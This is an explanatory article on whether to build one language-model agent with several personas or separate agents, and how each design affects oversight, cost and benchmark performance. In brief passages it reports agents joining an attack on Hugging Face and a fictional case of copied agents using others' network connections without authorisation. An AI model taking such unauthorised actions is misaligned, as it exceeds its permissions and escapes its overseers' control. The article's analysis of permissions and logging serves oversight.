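# One bot per task or one agent with many personas: multi-agent designs and the problem of overseeing them

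## Language-model agents and the two ways of giving them several jobs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, carries out tasks by operating other software, for example to search the web, edit files, send messages or make payments. People who have several jobs for such a program can use one agent that takes on a different role for each job, or a separate agent for each. Separate agents usually need a way to pass information to one another. Developers have tried both approaches since 2023. The choice affects how well the work gets done, what it costs, how much of the work a person can follow, and where that person has to look when something goes wrong.

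### From a model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context is everything available to it when it produces its next output: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents supplied, and the results of earlier actions. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a chat program simulates memory by resending the whole conversation each time. The context can hold only a limited amount of text. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts the limit for its main research agent at 200,000 tokens. The program cuts off text beyond that limit, so the agent saves its plan outside the context before it starts.

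The context usually begins with a system prompt, in which the developer sets out what the model is for and which rules apply. The system prompt or a later instruction can give the model a role, such as "you are the accountant". This kind of role is called a persona, and it exists only as instructions, with no separate process running it.

OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents*, a tutorial with working code, shows how a model that only writes text can act. In its example of customer service for an invented company, the developer writes two ordinary functions, one to look up an item and one to pay a refund, which serve as the model's tools. The program sends the model the conversation and a description of each tool. When a customer asks about a black boot, the model outputs a request that names the lookup function and supplies the search words. The program runs the function, adds the result to the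 conversation and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the model replies without requesting a tool. A model running in such a loop is an agent. Anthropic similarly defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

The split between model and program matters for supervision. If the context includes an instruction never to refund more than fifty dollars, the model may or may not follow it. But if the program has no refund function, no refund goes out, whatever the model writes.

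### One firm, three jobs

The owner of a small firm might want the mail read, the calendar kept and the bills paid. A supplier sends an email with an invoice and a request for a call on Thursday. A week earlier, the owner had written in passing that this supplier tends to overcharge.

In the first version, the owner installs a single multi-persona agent. Its instructions describe a mail reader, a calendar keeper and a bookkeeper, and it switches between them as the work requires. The personas share one context, so when the agent turns to the bills, it still has everything it read as mail reader, including the remark about overcharging. They usually share one set of tools too, so the agent always has access to the mailbox, the calendar and the bank account. It could pay the invoice while still acting as the mail reader. Unless the developer has added another check, only the instruction to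 leave payments to the bookkeeper prevents this.

In the second version, which uses one bot per task, the owner installs three agents. The mail bot can open the mailbox and send messages to the other two. The calendar bot can read and change the calendar, and it receives only what the mail bot forwards of the supplier's email. The bill bot can make payments, perhaps up to a limit that the bank enforces, but cannot open the mailbox. All three may well run on the same model. The remark about overcharging now reaches the bill bot only if the mail bot includes it in a message. To find out why the firm paid an inflated invoice, the owner has to read three records and the messages between the bots. The owner might also add an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the incoming work, assigns the parts and combines the results. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for one part of a task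 and that reports back to it.

### Where the designs came from

Multi-agent systems are older than language models. Engineers built them for problems that a single program handled badly, such as logistics or traffic control, and typically gave each agent only a local view and put none in charge. The agents exchanged messages in fixed formats, and the designers settled in advance what every message could mean. In one common scheme, an agent asks all the others who can do a job, those able to do it reply with bids, and a contract follows. Language models loosened these restrictions on messages, since two agents that both handle ordinary prose can exchange more or less anything.

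Li, Hammoud and colleagues explored that possibility early in *CAMEL* (2023). They argued that chat models needed a person to steer them, and that this person often lacked the expertise to do it well. For example, someone who knows nothing about trading will struggle to direct a model that is writing a trading program. So they had a second agent play the user. A human supplies a rough idea and two roles, such as stock trader and Python programmer, and a further agent turns the idea into a specific task. The trader then gives one instruction at a time, and the programmer answers each with a solution, until the trader declares the task done. Both agents receive the entire conversation at every turn, so they differ mainly in their system prompts.

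Keeping two agents in their roles was difficult. The programmer would start giving orders and the trader would obey them. Sometimes the programmer just repeated the instruction, or promised to do something and did nothing, and some pairs kept exchanging thanks and goodbyes. Li and colleagues wrote prohibitions into the prompts ("Never flip roles!") and had the program end any conversation in which the assistant gave an instruction, the user gave none for three rounds, or the exchange reached 40 messages. Human raters preferred the pair's solutions to a single answer from GPT-3.5 about three times in four. That result is now dated, and the comparison was uneven. The stronger GPT-4 had condensed the pair's whole conversation into the solution that raters saw, so the gain might have come from the extra text or from GPT-4's editing.

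A few months later, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, moved the conversation back into one model. They wanted fewer factual errors on tasks that draw on many fields, and they objected that earlier role-playing systems fixed the roles in advance and required several running models. In their method, Solo Performance Prompting, one model writes the whole exchange in a single context, starting with a list of the participants the task needs. In their worked example, the task is to write a story that includes the answers to several trivia questions. One question is about the last song on the second album by the singer Jay Chou, so the model introduces a "Jay Chou Fan". The participants offer what they know, and then a leading persona, the "AI Assistant", drafts the story, collects criticism from the others and revises until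 all of them are satisfied.

Wang and colleagues described their procedure as a simulation of collaboration among several agents, so the two designs were already closely related in 2023. They found a benefit with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, so the finding may be specific to the models of that year.

OpenAI's Swarm framework made it even harder to distinguish several agents from one agent with many personas. OpenAI released it on 11 October 2024, according to *OpenAI Swarm*, a write-up by the company noze. The project's own page, *Swarm*, labels it experimental and educational and warns against production use. The tutorial behind it says that a model performs well with a short list of instructions and a few tools, but less well as the developer adds more tasks to the same prompt. OpenAI therefore proposed loading only the instructions and tools for the current job and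 letting the model request a change through a handoff, which passes the conversation from one agent to the next. When the sales agent calls the function that transfers a conversation to refunds, the program swaps the system prompt and the list of tools, keeps the whole conversation, and adds a line that ends "Adopt persona immediately."

Agents linked by such a handoff are less separate than the firm's three bots. A bill bot that took over from the mail bot this way would have different tools, but it would have the mail bot's full conversation before it, as a persona would. According to the tutorial, one may call a set of instructions and tools a routine, an agent or an assistant. OpenAI has since replaced Swarm with a supported library, as Willison reported in *OpenAI Agents SDK*. OpenAI's later documentation, *Orchestration and handoffs*, distinguishes a handoff, after which the specialist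 takes over the conversation, from an arrangement in which a manager agent calls specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply.

### The disagreement of June 2025

By the middle of 2025, enough companies had built such systems to argue from experience. On 12 June, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the case against dividing the work in an article titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines an agent that must build a copy of Flappy Bird and splits the job between two subagents. One misreads its part and produces a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., while the other produces a bird that moves wrongly. The agent that has to combine their work is left with both mistakes.

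Yan thought that showing each subagent the original request was not enough, because in real use the request takes shape over many turns, and any detail along the way may change how to read it. His first principle is therefore that agents should share full traces, meaning the recorded sequence of each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Sharing traces still doesn't keep two subagents consistent when they work at the same time, since neither can see what the other is doing at that moment. They may understand the task perfectly and still deliver a bird and a background in clashing styles. Every action involves unstated decisions, and when agents make them differently, the pieces don't fit together. In the firm, the mail bot might assure the supplier of payment by Friday while the bill bot, with equally good reason, schedules it for the end of the month.

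Yan concluded that developers should by default use one agent that works through its steps in a single continuous sequence, with a second model to condense the history if it grows too long. He named Swarm among the libraries he saw as encouraging the wrong designs. That seems a little unfair, because Swarm's handoffs pass on the whole conversation and keep only one agent active at a time, which is close to what he recommended. His argument applies better to agents that work in parallel with partial information.

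Anthropic's post appeared the next day and described such a system. In its research feature, a lead agent plans an inquiry and starts several subagents, which search in parallel, each in its own context, and return condensed findings. Anthropic argued that research is largely the compression of many pages into a few facts, so it helps to have each subagent read its own share of the pages and pass only the results to the lead agent. Separate contexts also make one subagent's early guesses less likely to influence the others. The company thought the design worked mainly because it let the system use enough tokens on the problem, which also made it expensive.

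The two posts agree on more than their titles suggest. Anthropic reported its own version of the Flappy Bird trouble. When its subagents were asked to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent write fuller assignments, with an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. Yan would have said that no assignment can be full enough. Anthropic's answer is probably good enough for searching, because two subagents that overlap waste money but don't break anything. It is much less convincing for building software. Anthropic itself called tasks in which all agents need the same context a poor fit for multi-agent systems, and said that most coding offers less truly parallel work than research does.

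Ten months later, Yan (2026) observed in *Multi-Agents* that both posts had recommended extra agents primarily for read-only tasks. His own position had also changed. Cognition now ran systems in which several agents contributed analysis or criticism while a single agent made the changes, and a manager agent could hand larger pieces of work to others. He still considered networks of freely negotiating agents "mostly a distraction".

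### Models trained to work together

That judgement dates from April 2026, and events soon cast doubt on it. A swarm, in current usage, is a large number of agents that pursue a common goal and can affect or message one another, with or without a leader. The newsletter Understanding AI opened its account of swarms with two OpenAI cases from later that year. In July, hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and divided themselves into teams without being told to. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem.

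Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who had earlier built programs that beat people at poker, gave the background in a series of interviews. In June 2025, the month of the two posts, he had compared the AI systems of the day to cavemen because each worked alone, without anything like a civilisation to draw on. He thought developers' attempts to make them cooperate had relied on too much handholding. Cooperation was also difficult because OpenAI had trained its reasoning models to work through problems on their own, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some models in environments that contain other agents, gives them tools for messaging one another and encourages them to reach objectives jointly.

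Yan had met the same gap as a customer. Subagents at Cognition did not send their manager news for the rest of the team unless engineers worked to make them do it, and he blamed training that had never required it. In 2025 he had guessed that the skill would "come for free" as agents got better at communicating with people. Brown's account only partly supports this guess. He credited the progress mainly to more general and more powerful models, but he also called multi-agent behaviour very difficult to train and gave few details of how OpenAI did it. He was also cautious about the mathematical result, and would not attribute even a tenth of it to the number of agents.

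In the older systems, people decided how to arrange the agents. Li and colleagues decided that the trader instructs and the programmer answers, and a Swarm developer specifies which agents each agent may hand over to. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's newer agents make up their own structure to suit the task. An owner who installs three such bots still decides which of them can reach the bank account, but the bots may work out between themselves who tells what to whom.

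## What makes two agents rather than one agent with two personas

The owner of the small firm can decide which bot reaches the bank account only if the software keeps the bots apart, and the bots' names don't show whether it does. OpenAI's documentation for Swarm notes that an agent can be a single step in a workflow as well as "someone who does X". It is more useful to ask in which of five respects a system separates two jobs, since it can separate them in some respects and not others.

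### Five separations

Two jobs have separate contexts if the model, while doing one, cannot see the text it read while doing the other. This includes memory, which the program stores between sessions, usually in files, and later loads back into the context. The owner can test for separation by asking the bookkeeper which day the supplier wanted to talk. A bookkeeper persona can answer because the email is in its context, while a bill bot can answer only if the mail bot passed that detail on.

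Tools and permissions are separate if the program allows an action for one job and blocks it for the other. Instructing the model not to make payments doesn't separate them, because the model may ignore the instruction. To block payments by a mail bot, the developer can leave the payment function off its list of tools, or the bank can reject its login. Rejecting the login is stronger because it still works if the bot finds another route to the bank.

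Separate bots can take turns or work in parallel, but personas in one context take turns because the model is writing one continuous text.

The jobs may also run on different underlying models. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (Wu and Markchom, 2026) distinguishes systems that give each agent its own model from systems that give one shared model several prompts. In the paper's own system for answering questions about cartoons, one agent describes the picture, another answers the question and a critic checks the answer. All three normally use GPT-4o-mini. One comparison replaced only the describer with an off-the-shelf captioning model, leaving the prompts, settings and critic's procedure unchanged, and accuracy fell on both sets of cartoons. The experiment is small and the task unusual, but it shows that a developer can change the model behind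 one agent without changing anything else.

The last separation is the identity shown to users and in logs, and a system can treat the two differently. Swarm, for example, labels every message in its record with the name of the agent that produced it, whether or not the customer sees that name.

| Separation | One agent with three personas | Three bots |
|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | One context; the bookkeeper has all the mail in view | One context each; the bill bot has only what the mail bot forwards |
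| Tools and permissions | Usually one set for all jobs, divided only by instructions | One set each; only the bill bot can pay |
| Time of running | In turn | In turn or in parallel |
| Underlying model | Usually one | Often the same one, but the owner can mix |
| Identity shown to users and in logs | One name or three; one record | One name or three; three records and the messages between them |

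The row on context distinguishes the two designs, while the rows on models and names hardly do. Context is a good basis for counting agents because a model keeps nothing between calls, so two runs of the same model with the same tools can differ only through chance and what is in their contexts. There are two agents when two loops run on separate contexts and neither context automatically receives what enters the other. If everything goes into one context, there is one agent, even if it uses several names.

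This count leaves out permissions, which often matter more to the owner. Two bots with separate contexts and the same bank login are two agents, but either can empty the account. Anyone describing a system should therefore specify both how many agents it has and what is kept separate between them.

The five are also not perfectly independent. Agents that work in parallel cannot see each other's current steps, so their contexts are at least temporarily separate. Agents with separate contexts don't have to work in parallel, though, because they can wait for one another.

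### Handoffs and subagents

In OpenAI's Swarm, agents hand off to one another within one shared conversation, though each has its own tools and its own name in the log. A developer can choose a different model for each agent, but the code in OpenAI's tutorial gives them all the same default. After a handoff, that code keeps calling the first agent's model until the turn ends. Judged by whether they share context, these agents are one agent whose persona and tools change together.

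The separation of tools is also weaker than it looks. In the tutorial's larger example, the sales agent has no refund function, but it can transfer the customer back to triage, which can transfer them to issues and repairs, which does have one. The model requests both transfers, so one continuous conversation can gain the refund function in two steps. The program requires a typed confirmation before it places an order, but not before it pays a refund. In the firm with three bots, the mail bot's context never gains the payment function. The mail bot can ask for a payment, but the bill bot responds to the request in its own context.

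OpenAI's replacement for Swarm also passes on the entire conversation by default during a handoff, but the developer can add a filter that changes what the next agent receives. *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for the software that Britain's AI Security Institute uses to test models, describes a similar default, except that the software removes system prompts. Instructions written for one agent easily confuse another, especially when they mention tools that the other doesn't have. If a developer filters the history down to a two-line summary, the contexts are separate and the handoff connects two agents. Such a system may differ by only a few lines of code from one that passes on the full history, and the developers of both will say that they use handoffs.

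A subagent called like a tool is a separate agent, even though the user never meets it. In an example from OpenAI's current guide, a research assistant calls a summariser through a function named "summarize_text". To the research assistant this looks like any other tool, but a subagent works in its own context. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source framework for personal agents, explains that the orchestrator receives only the result, not the reasoning behind it. The subagent can also have its own tools and model, and the orchestrator may wait for it or start several at once.

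OpenAI's summariser is a borderline example of an agent. It has instructions but no tools, so it only reads a text and writes a shorter one. Calling it an agent does no harm, but it is closer to an ordinary function that uses a model, and a supervisor has little to check apart from the summary.

The same guide advises developers to start with one agent and to add specialists only if doing so materially helps to isolate capabilities, isolate policies, clarify prompts or make traces easier to read. It does not list giving each job its own persona as a reason. The four reasons correspond fairly well to the separations of tools, context and logged identity.

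### Personas with memories of their own

Suppose the owner keeps the single agent but gives each persona a memory file. When the agent becomes the bookkeeper, the program loads the bookkeeper's notes from previous months. Each persona now has its own notes, but they all still share a conversation that includes this morning's emails, so this is still one agent.

SemaClaw, which Zhu and colleagues built at the appliance maker Midea, is an intermediate design that takes the division further by separating an agent's identity, which the developers call its soul, from its workspace. The soul is a file that sets out the agent's role, style and lasting constraints. The workspace is the agent's current project folder, along with that project's conventions and instructions. A memory file of accumulated knowledge sits between the two. Each time the program calls the model, it inserts all three under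 separate headings so that the model can distinguish standing rules about its role from rules for the current project.

An agent instance keeps the same soul for as long as it runs, but its workspace can change mid-session without ending the conversation. In the firm, a single assistant with one name and one manner could move from the mail workspace to the accounts workspace and follow the instructions there, doing several jobs without changing persona. Because the conversation continues, the contexts are no more separate than those of the mail reader and the bookkeeper, so this is also one agent.

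SemaClaw can also run a team whose members have separate contexts. Each member has its own folder containing its soul, memory and 50 days of conversation logs. An orchestrator sees a list of the members, divides the task and specifies which parts depend on which others. The program starts each member once the parts its work depends on have ended. That member receives the overall goal, the results of those parts and the status of the rest, but not the other members' conversations or memories. The whole team may, however, share the orchestrator's working folder during the task. Zhu and colleagues call the members persistent personas, but by the test of context they are separate agents, even when many run in the same process.

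As Zhu and colleagues describe it, SemaClaw sets permissions by the kind of tool, not by which agent is using it. Internal tools, such as memory search, run without approval. By default, anything that reaches outside the system, including file operations, needs a person's consent for each use. A mail bot and a bill bot built this way would have separate memories, but both would need the owner's approval before contacting the bank.

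Zhu and colleagues prefer persistent agents to agents that an orchestrator creates for one task and then discards. Unlike a new agent, a code reviewer that has handled dozens of reviews can search its records of them. They don't report how much this improves the reviews. Their example of disposable agents is Swarm, where they write that what one agent has worked out does not automatically reach the next. According to OpenAI's documentation, however, the whole chat history passes to the next agent. Swarm's agents lack a lasting memory, but within one conversation they share more than SemaClaw's team members do.

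The soul is a piece of text that the program has to keep supplying. When a conversation fills three quarters of the permitted context, SemaClaw has a model condense it. The condensed version no longer contains the soul file, so the program adds the file again. The file can also change. If a series of edits turns the code reviewer's soul into that of a general assistant, the program will still send it code to review, because it finds agents by matching their names exactly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way of detecting this. Someone who reads an agent's name in a log may therefore find the right folder but be wrong about what the agent now does.

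### What users see and how the work is divided

Anthropic's research feature shows the user a single assistant in one chat window, although several agents with separate contexts work in parallel behind it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) defines a multi-persona system as one that presents several personas to the user at once, each with its own opinions or expertise. In a multi-agent system, several autonomous agents work in parallel on a complex goal. These definitions separate what users see from how the system divides the work.

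They focus on what users see. They argue that a chatbot giving a single finished answer in a confident voice encourages people to leave the thinking to it, narrows their opinions and hides differences between cultures. They would rather show several voices side by side, and in their mock-up a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question. The same model would typically produce all four answers, perhaps with shared context and memory, so their proposal needs only one agent.

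The firm's three-persona agent uses personas such as the mail reader and the bookkeeper to divide up jobs, not to disagree in front of the owner, who may never see the agent switch between them. Ghosh and colleagues would class such an agent as single-persona if it always addresses the owner in one voice. Neither usage is wrong, but a claim about one kind of persona may not apply to the other. For example, evidence that people think harder when a Skeptic and an Optimist disagree does not show whether a bookkeeper persona pays invoices correctly.

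What users see can vary independently of how the system divides the work. One agent can speak in one voice, as an ordinary chatbot does, or write the lines for a whole panel. Many agents can share one voice, as in Anthropic's feature, or each can speak for itself. Ghosh and colleagues place two experiments in this last group. In one, from 2024, agents with different roles discussed a creative task in three phases and scored higher on originality than a single agent that took on the same kind of roles alone. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the variety came from real exchange between agents, not just from different labels. That seems plausible, but it rests on one set of creativity tests with models that are now old.

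An owner can't reliably tell what a system can do from what appears on the screen. Three named assistants may share one context and one bank login, while what looks like a single assistant may be a dozen agents, only one of which can make payments. The owner has to check the configuration, or a log that records contexts and permissions along with names.

### Whether copies of one model are one agent

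Identical copies that work in parallel are the hardest case. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a fictional example set in 2030. A user lets an assistant based on Claude improve a slow internet connection, and the assistant starts 17 copies of itself. Agents based on other companies' models also take part. Three months later, the FBI reports that the user's home network has been using other people's connections without authorisation, including a defence contractor's. The agent that approved the route had identified itself by a Claude name and a build number, but nobody claims it, and some of the agents no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or 18, because each has its own task and memory.

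The 18 copies are separate agents by the test of context, because their contexts diverge as soon as each copy receives its own task. They also run at the same time. They share a model, a name and perhaps their tools. A multi-agent system is called homogeneous if all its agents run on the same model, and most of the systems described so far are or could be homogeneous.

Someone might object that this only counts texts. A trained model is a fixed mathematical function, and copying it onto another computer doesn't create a second function. The 18 copies are one function applied to 18 texts, much as three personas are one function applied to a text that assigns it three roles. On this view, the firm's owner has one agent in either design, with the same habits and blind spots, and the three bots differ from the three personas only in administrative details.

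The objection has some force, but identity is less clear-cut than it assumes. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems with Pando, a grove of aspens that are genetically one organism. The trunks share their genes and, in a sense, the purpose of reproducing them. But it is unclear whether a cutting planted elsewhere would still be part of Pando, or whether a branch grafted on from a different aspen would become part of it. The essay finds no single right answer, but it grants that treating each trunk as an individual is useful in practice. For example, someone looking for a diseased trunk has to tell the trunks apart, even if the grove is one organism.

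An owner can take the same attitude to the bots. Even if all three are one agent in some deeper sense, the bill bot still cannot open the mailbox, and the owner still has three records to read after a bad payment. Those facts depend on contexts and permissions, not on how we define identity. Calling the bots three individuals also gives no protection if they all hold the same bank password. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) are similarly practical about whether AI systems can be persons. They give up the search for one essential definition and consider which obligations it would be useful to confer on such systems, for example so that someone or something is accountable.

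Arbel and colleagues would accept part of this reply. They distinguish two tasks for the law, thin and thick identification. Thin identification connects each action of an AI system to a human who can answer for it. Good records of contexts and permissions help a lot with this, because they show which agent acted, with whose authority and on what information. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever misbehaved and gives it a reason to behave differently. Contexts and permissions are not enough for this. The access rights of the 18 copies would look the same whether the copies pursued one goal and responded to a penalty as a single unit or had come to pursue competing goals.

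Arbel and colleagues nonetheless propose a solution that relies on permissions. They want the law to recognise a company that humans own and AI systems run. The company's acts would count only if they carried its digital certificate, and the AI manager holding the certificate could pass limited powers to other agents. Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share real control only with agents that have the same goals, since a mistake could lose the company its money and computing power. They also expect companies that choose badly to fail. Both predictions are about a market that does not yet exist. The certificate is easier to defend, because it would let a court establish which company had acted without first deciding how many agents were inside it.

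The objection still matters when the owner wants a second opinion. If the bill bot and a checking bot run on the same model, they are two agents with different information and powers, but they may well make the same mistake about an invoice. Separating their contexts can stop one bot's wrong guess from reaching the other, but it doesn't prevent errors that both bring from their training.

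## Whether one agent can play all the parts

If the firm's three bots all run on the same model, one agent might produce the same work by playing the mail bot, the calendar bot and the bill bot in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and several American universities, gives a precise version of this argument, with a short proof and experiments. The researchers conclude that developers of a homogeneous (single-model) system should always compare it with a single agent that plays every role.

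### The simulation argument

The researchers describe a workflow as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is an agent, which consists of a model, a system prompt and a set of tools. Each arrow is a route from one agent to another, and it can carry a condition, such as "if the email contains an invoice", or code that changes the message on the way. In a homogeneous workflow, all the agents use the same model.

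In the multi-agent version, the history at first contains only the task. At each step, a routing rule picks an agent based on the history. The program calls the model with that agent's system prompt and the history, runs any tool the model requests, and adds the model's message and the tool's result to the history. The single-agent version keeps one conversation and uses the same routing rule. At each step, it switches to the chosen agent's system prompt and calls the same model with the same history.

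According to Proposition 1, every possible transcript is equally likely in the two versions if three conditions hold:

- A tool that receives the same input always has the same effect.
- The routing rule uses only the visible history and the tools' results.
- The model chooses its words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the likeliest next token, or both versions use the same random numbers.

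The proof is by induction. Both versions begin with the same task, so their histories match before the first step. Suppose the histories match after some number of steps. The routing rule then picks the same agent in both versions. The model receives the same prompt and history, so it writes the same message, and the tool returns the same result. The histories therefore match after the next step, and so on to the end. This works because a model keeps nothing between calls, so it makes no difference whether the developer counts two calls as one agent or two.

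### Which premises hold

The condition on word choice is stricter than the result requires. If both versions choose words at random with the same settings, individual runs will differ, but any given transcript is as likely from one version as from the other. Fixed choices matter only for reproducing a particular run, which is difficult even with randomness turned down. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and one workflow's scores still had a standard deviation of 1.6 points over three runs.

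Real tools often break the condition on tools. A bank balance, for example, depends on what customers did that morning. This barely weakens the argument, because two runs of the same three bots would diverge for the same reason. The routing condition fits workflows that people write as code, but not agents that use private notes to decide whom to contact. In the proof, agents also act one at a time, so a single agent that plays parallel agents in turn may take much longer than they would running together.

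The list omits the most important premise, which is that every agent in the proof receives the whole history. Such agents were never separate by the test of context, and they resemble Swarm's agents after a handoff. For them, the proposition is nearly a tautology, because it compares one agent with changing personas to itself.

The firm's bots are different, because the mail bot may not forward the remark about overcharging. A single agent with that remark in its context would send the model a different text than the bookkeeper bot would, so the induction fails at that step. The owner could have the program hide the mail before the bookkeeper's turn, but the two jobs would then have separate contexts and so count as two agents again. The paper's definitions allow for this case, since an arrow can change a message and the cost formula lets the length of the visible text vary by agent, but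 its proof does not cover it.

*SPASM* (2026), a paper on generating dialogue between simulated characters, shows that a system with a separate prompt for each role can do anything a system with one prompt can if both use the same model, because a developer can always give both roles the same prompt. This result is compatible with Proposition 1, despite seeming to contradict it, because the single agent in Proposition 1 changes its prompt at every step, while the one in *SPASM* keeps the same prompt throughout.

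### The cache and the cost

The researchers' proof replaces the system prompt at each step, but the program they ran in their experiments adds each new role prompt to the end of the conversation as a user message and leaves the old ones in place. When the agent becomes the bookkeeper, it can still see the instructions for the mail reader and the calendar keeper. A separate bookkeeper agent would receive different input, so the proposition no longer guarantees that the two would give the same answer.

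They did this to save computation. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in each attention layer, and uses them when processing later tokens. The program can store these lists in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, but each list depends on the text before it. If the program replaces the system prompt at the top, it has to discard nearly everything stored for the text below. If it adds the new prompt at the end instead, the cache remains valid. The proof covers only the program that replaces the prompt, so it doesn't apply to the one that saves a lot of computation.

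Let L be the number of tokens visible at a step, ΔL the number added since the previous step, and g the number the model writes. The researchers' formulas, summed over all steps, are:

- separate agents without a shared cache: cost proportional to Σ (L + g)
- one agent with a cache: cost proportional to Σ (ΔL + g)

Suppose the text starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 500 between steps. Over five steps, the separate agents read 2,000 + 2,500 + 3,000 + 3,500 + 4,000 = 15,000 tokens. The single agent reads 2,000 tokens once and 500 tokens four times, or 4,000 in all. Both designs write the same number of tokens.

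The 15,000 figure is close to the worst case for separate agents, because each one reads everything. If the bill bot received a 200-token message instead of 3,000 tokens of history, much of the saving would disappear. Agents on the same model can also share a cache for any opening text they have in common.

### What the experiments found

The researchers took their workflows from two automatic design methods. In AFlow, an earlier method, a stronger model proposes changes to a workflow, and the program tests each new version and builds on those that score well. In OneFlow, their own method, one model reads the records of failed attempts and proposes a change, and a second model revises the proposal to make it cheaper. The program then ranks the results by performance minus cost, with a weight on each, which favours fewer agents with longer prompts.

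GPT-4o-mini then ran each workflow, once as separate agents and once as a single agent. The table shows scores out of 100, with dollar costs in brackets. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HotpotQA and DROP contain questions about texts.

| Benchmark | AFlow, separate | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, separate | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 (0.198) | 91.1 (0.198) | 91.6 (0.026) | 92.1 (0.020) |
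| MBPP | 78.8 (0.393) | 78.8 (0.283) | 81.1 (0.070) | 81.4 (0.063) |
| GSM8K | 93.6 (1.134) | 92.9 (0.697) | 93.0 (0.623) | 93.3 (0.387) |
| MATH | 55.6 (2.343) | 53.8 (2.039) | 53.4 (0.819) | 54.1 (0.677) |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 (1.438) | 68.4 (0.530) | 73.5 (0.278) | 73.5 (0.278) |
| DROP | 83.1 (0.771) | 81.1 (0.345) | 81.1 (0.322) | 81.7 (0.284) |

The researchers write that the single agent matches or slightly exceeds the separate ones. That is true of OneFlow but overstates the result for AFlow, whose single agent did worse on four of the six benchmarks. On HotpotQA, AFlow's single agent cost 63% less but scored 3.7 points lower, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. OneFlow was an easier case. Its two HotpotQA versions used exactly the same number of tokens, so that workflow was probably a single call, with nothing to merge.

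The dollar figures for the single agent are estimates. OpenAI runs GPT-4o-mini on its own servers, so the researchers could not operate the cache themselves. Instead, they counted each token in the final conversation once, as if the cache were ideal. The savings in the table therefore result partly from that assumption.

For a direct measurement, the researchers ran HumanEval on Qwen-3 8B, an open model, with a working cache. The single agent raised AFlow's score from 86.8% to 90.5%, a gain of about five of the 131 problems, and OneFlow's from 87.0% to 87.4%. The average time per problem fell only slightly with AFlow, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds, and rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds with OneFlow, whose throughput fell by 31%.

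The single agent also received more text. AFlow's input rose from 2,302 to 3,269 tokens per problem, which the researchers attribute to accumulated history. This implies that the separate agents had not received all of that history. The higher score may therefore come from the extra text, which would favour a shared context but would not show that the two versions are equivalent.

The comparison includes Solo Performance Prompting, a 2023 method in which one model writes every panelist's part in a discussion. With GPT-4o-mini, its average scores are identical to those of step-by-step prompting on five of six benchmarks, which looks like a copying error. With Qwen-3 8B, it scored 84.7% on HumanEval and took 32 seconds per problem, while step-by-step prompting scored 83.5% and took 2.6 seconds.

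The argument does not extend to agents on different models, which cannot share a cache and may answer the same text differently. In a small trial, AFlow designed workflows that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. On DROP, the combination scored 85.5, which was higher than any workflow using only GPT-4o-mini, but the best workflow using only Haiku scored 87.5. The combination may have beaten the GPT-4o-mini workflows only because it included the better model.

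### Turning agents into skills

A developer can give one agent a library of skills to choose from instead of a sequence of role prompts. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) defines a skill as a description the model uses to choose it, instructions for carrying it out and, where necessary, an external tool.

Li's conversion of a multi-agent system, which she calls compilation, has three phases. First, a model breaks each agent's role into capabilities, so the bill bot might become "check an invoice" and "schedule a payment". It then decides whether each capability needs a tool or can be done by reasoning alone. Finally, it turns the arrows between agents into instructions about output. If the mail bot used to pass invoices to the bill bot, the mail-reading skill now includes an instruction to produce output that the invoice-checking skill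 can use.

Li gives three conditions for a faithful conversion. The agents' exchanges must fit into a sequence without losing information, all agents must use the same model, and their outputs must depend only on a shared history, with no private state. The simulation proof relies on the third condition without stating it. The firm's three bots don't meet that condition, so converting them would change the information available for each job. It would also merge their permissions.

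Li excludes systems that rely on independent parallel samples or private information. She also excludes debates, because the debaters have opposed aims. That exclusion is doubtful, since two debaters who take turns, read the whole transcript and run on the same model meet all three conditions that Li presents as sufficient. She accepts a writer and a critic who work in a loop, and it is hard to see why a model could play those two but not two opponents.

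In Li's tests, a single call to GPT-4o-mini replaced three or four agents, writing one marked section for each skill. Accuracy went from 94% to 92% on GSM8K and from 84% to 88% on HotpotQA. The single call used 54% fewer tokens on average and took about half the time. Both versions scored 100% on HumanEval, but she checked only whether the code was syntactically valid, not whether it worked. The agent also didn't have to choose which skills to use in these tests, since each task called for all of them in a known order.

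### When there are too many skills

Li tested the choice separately. She generated a library of up to 200 skills, showed the model a task and the list of descriptions, and asked for the identifier of the right skill. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time with 200. She fitted this curve to the results:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

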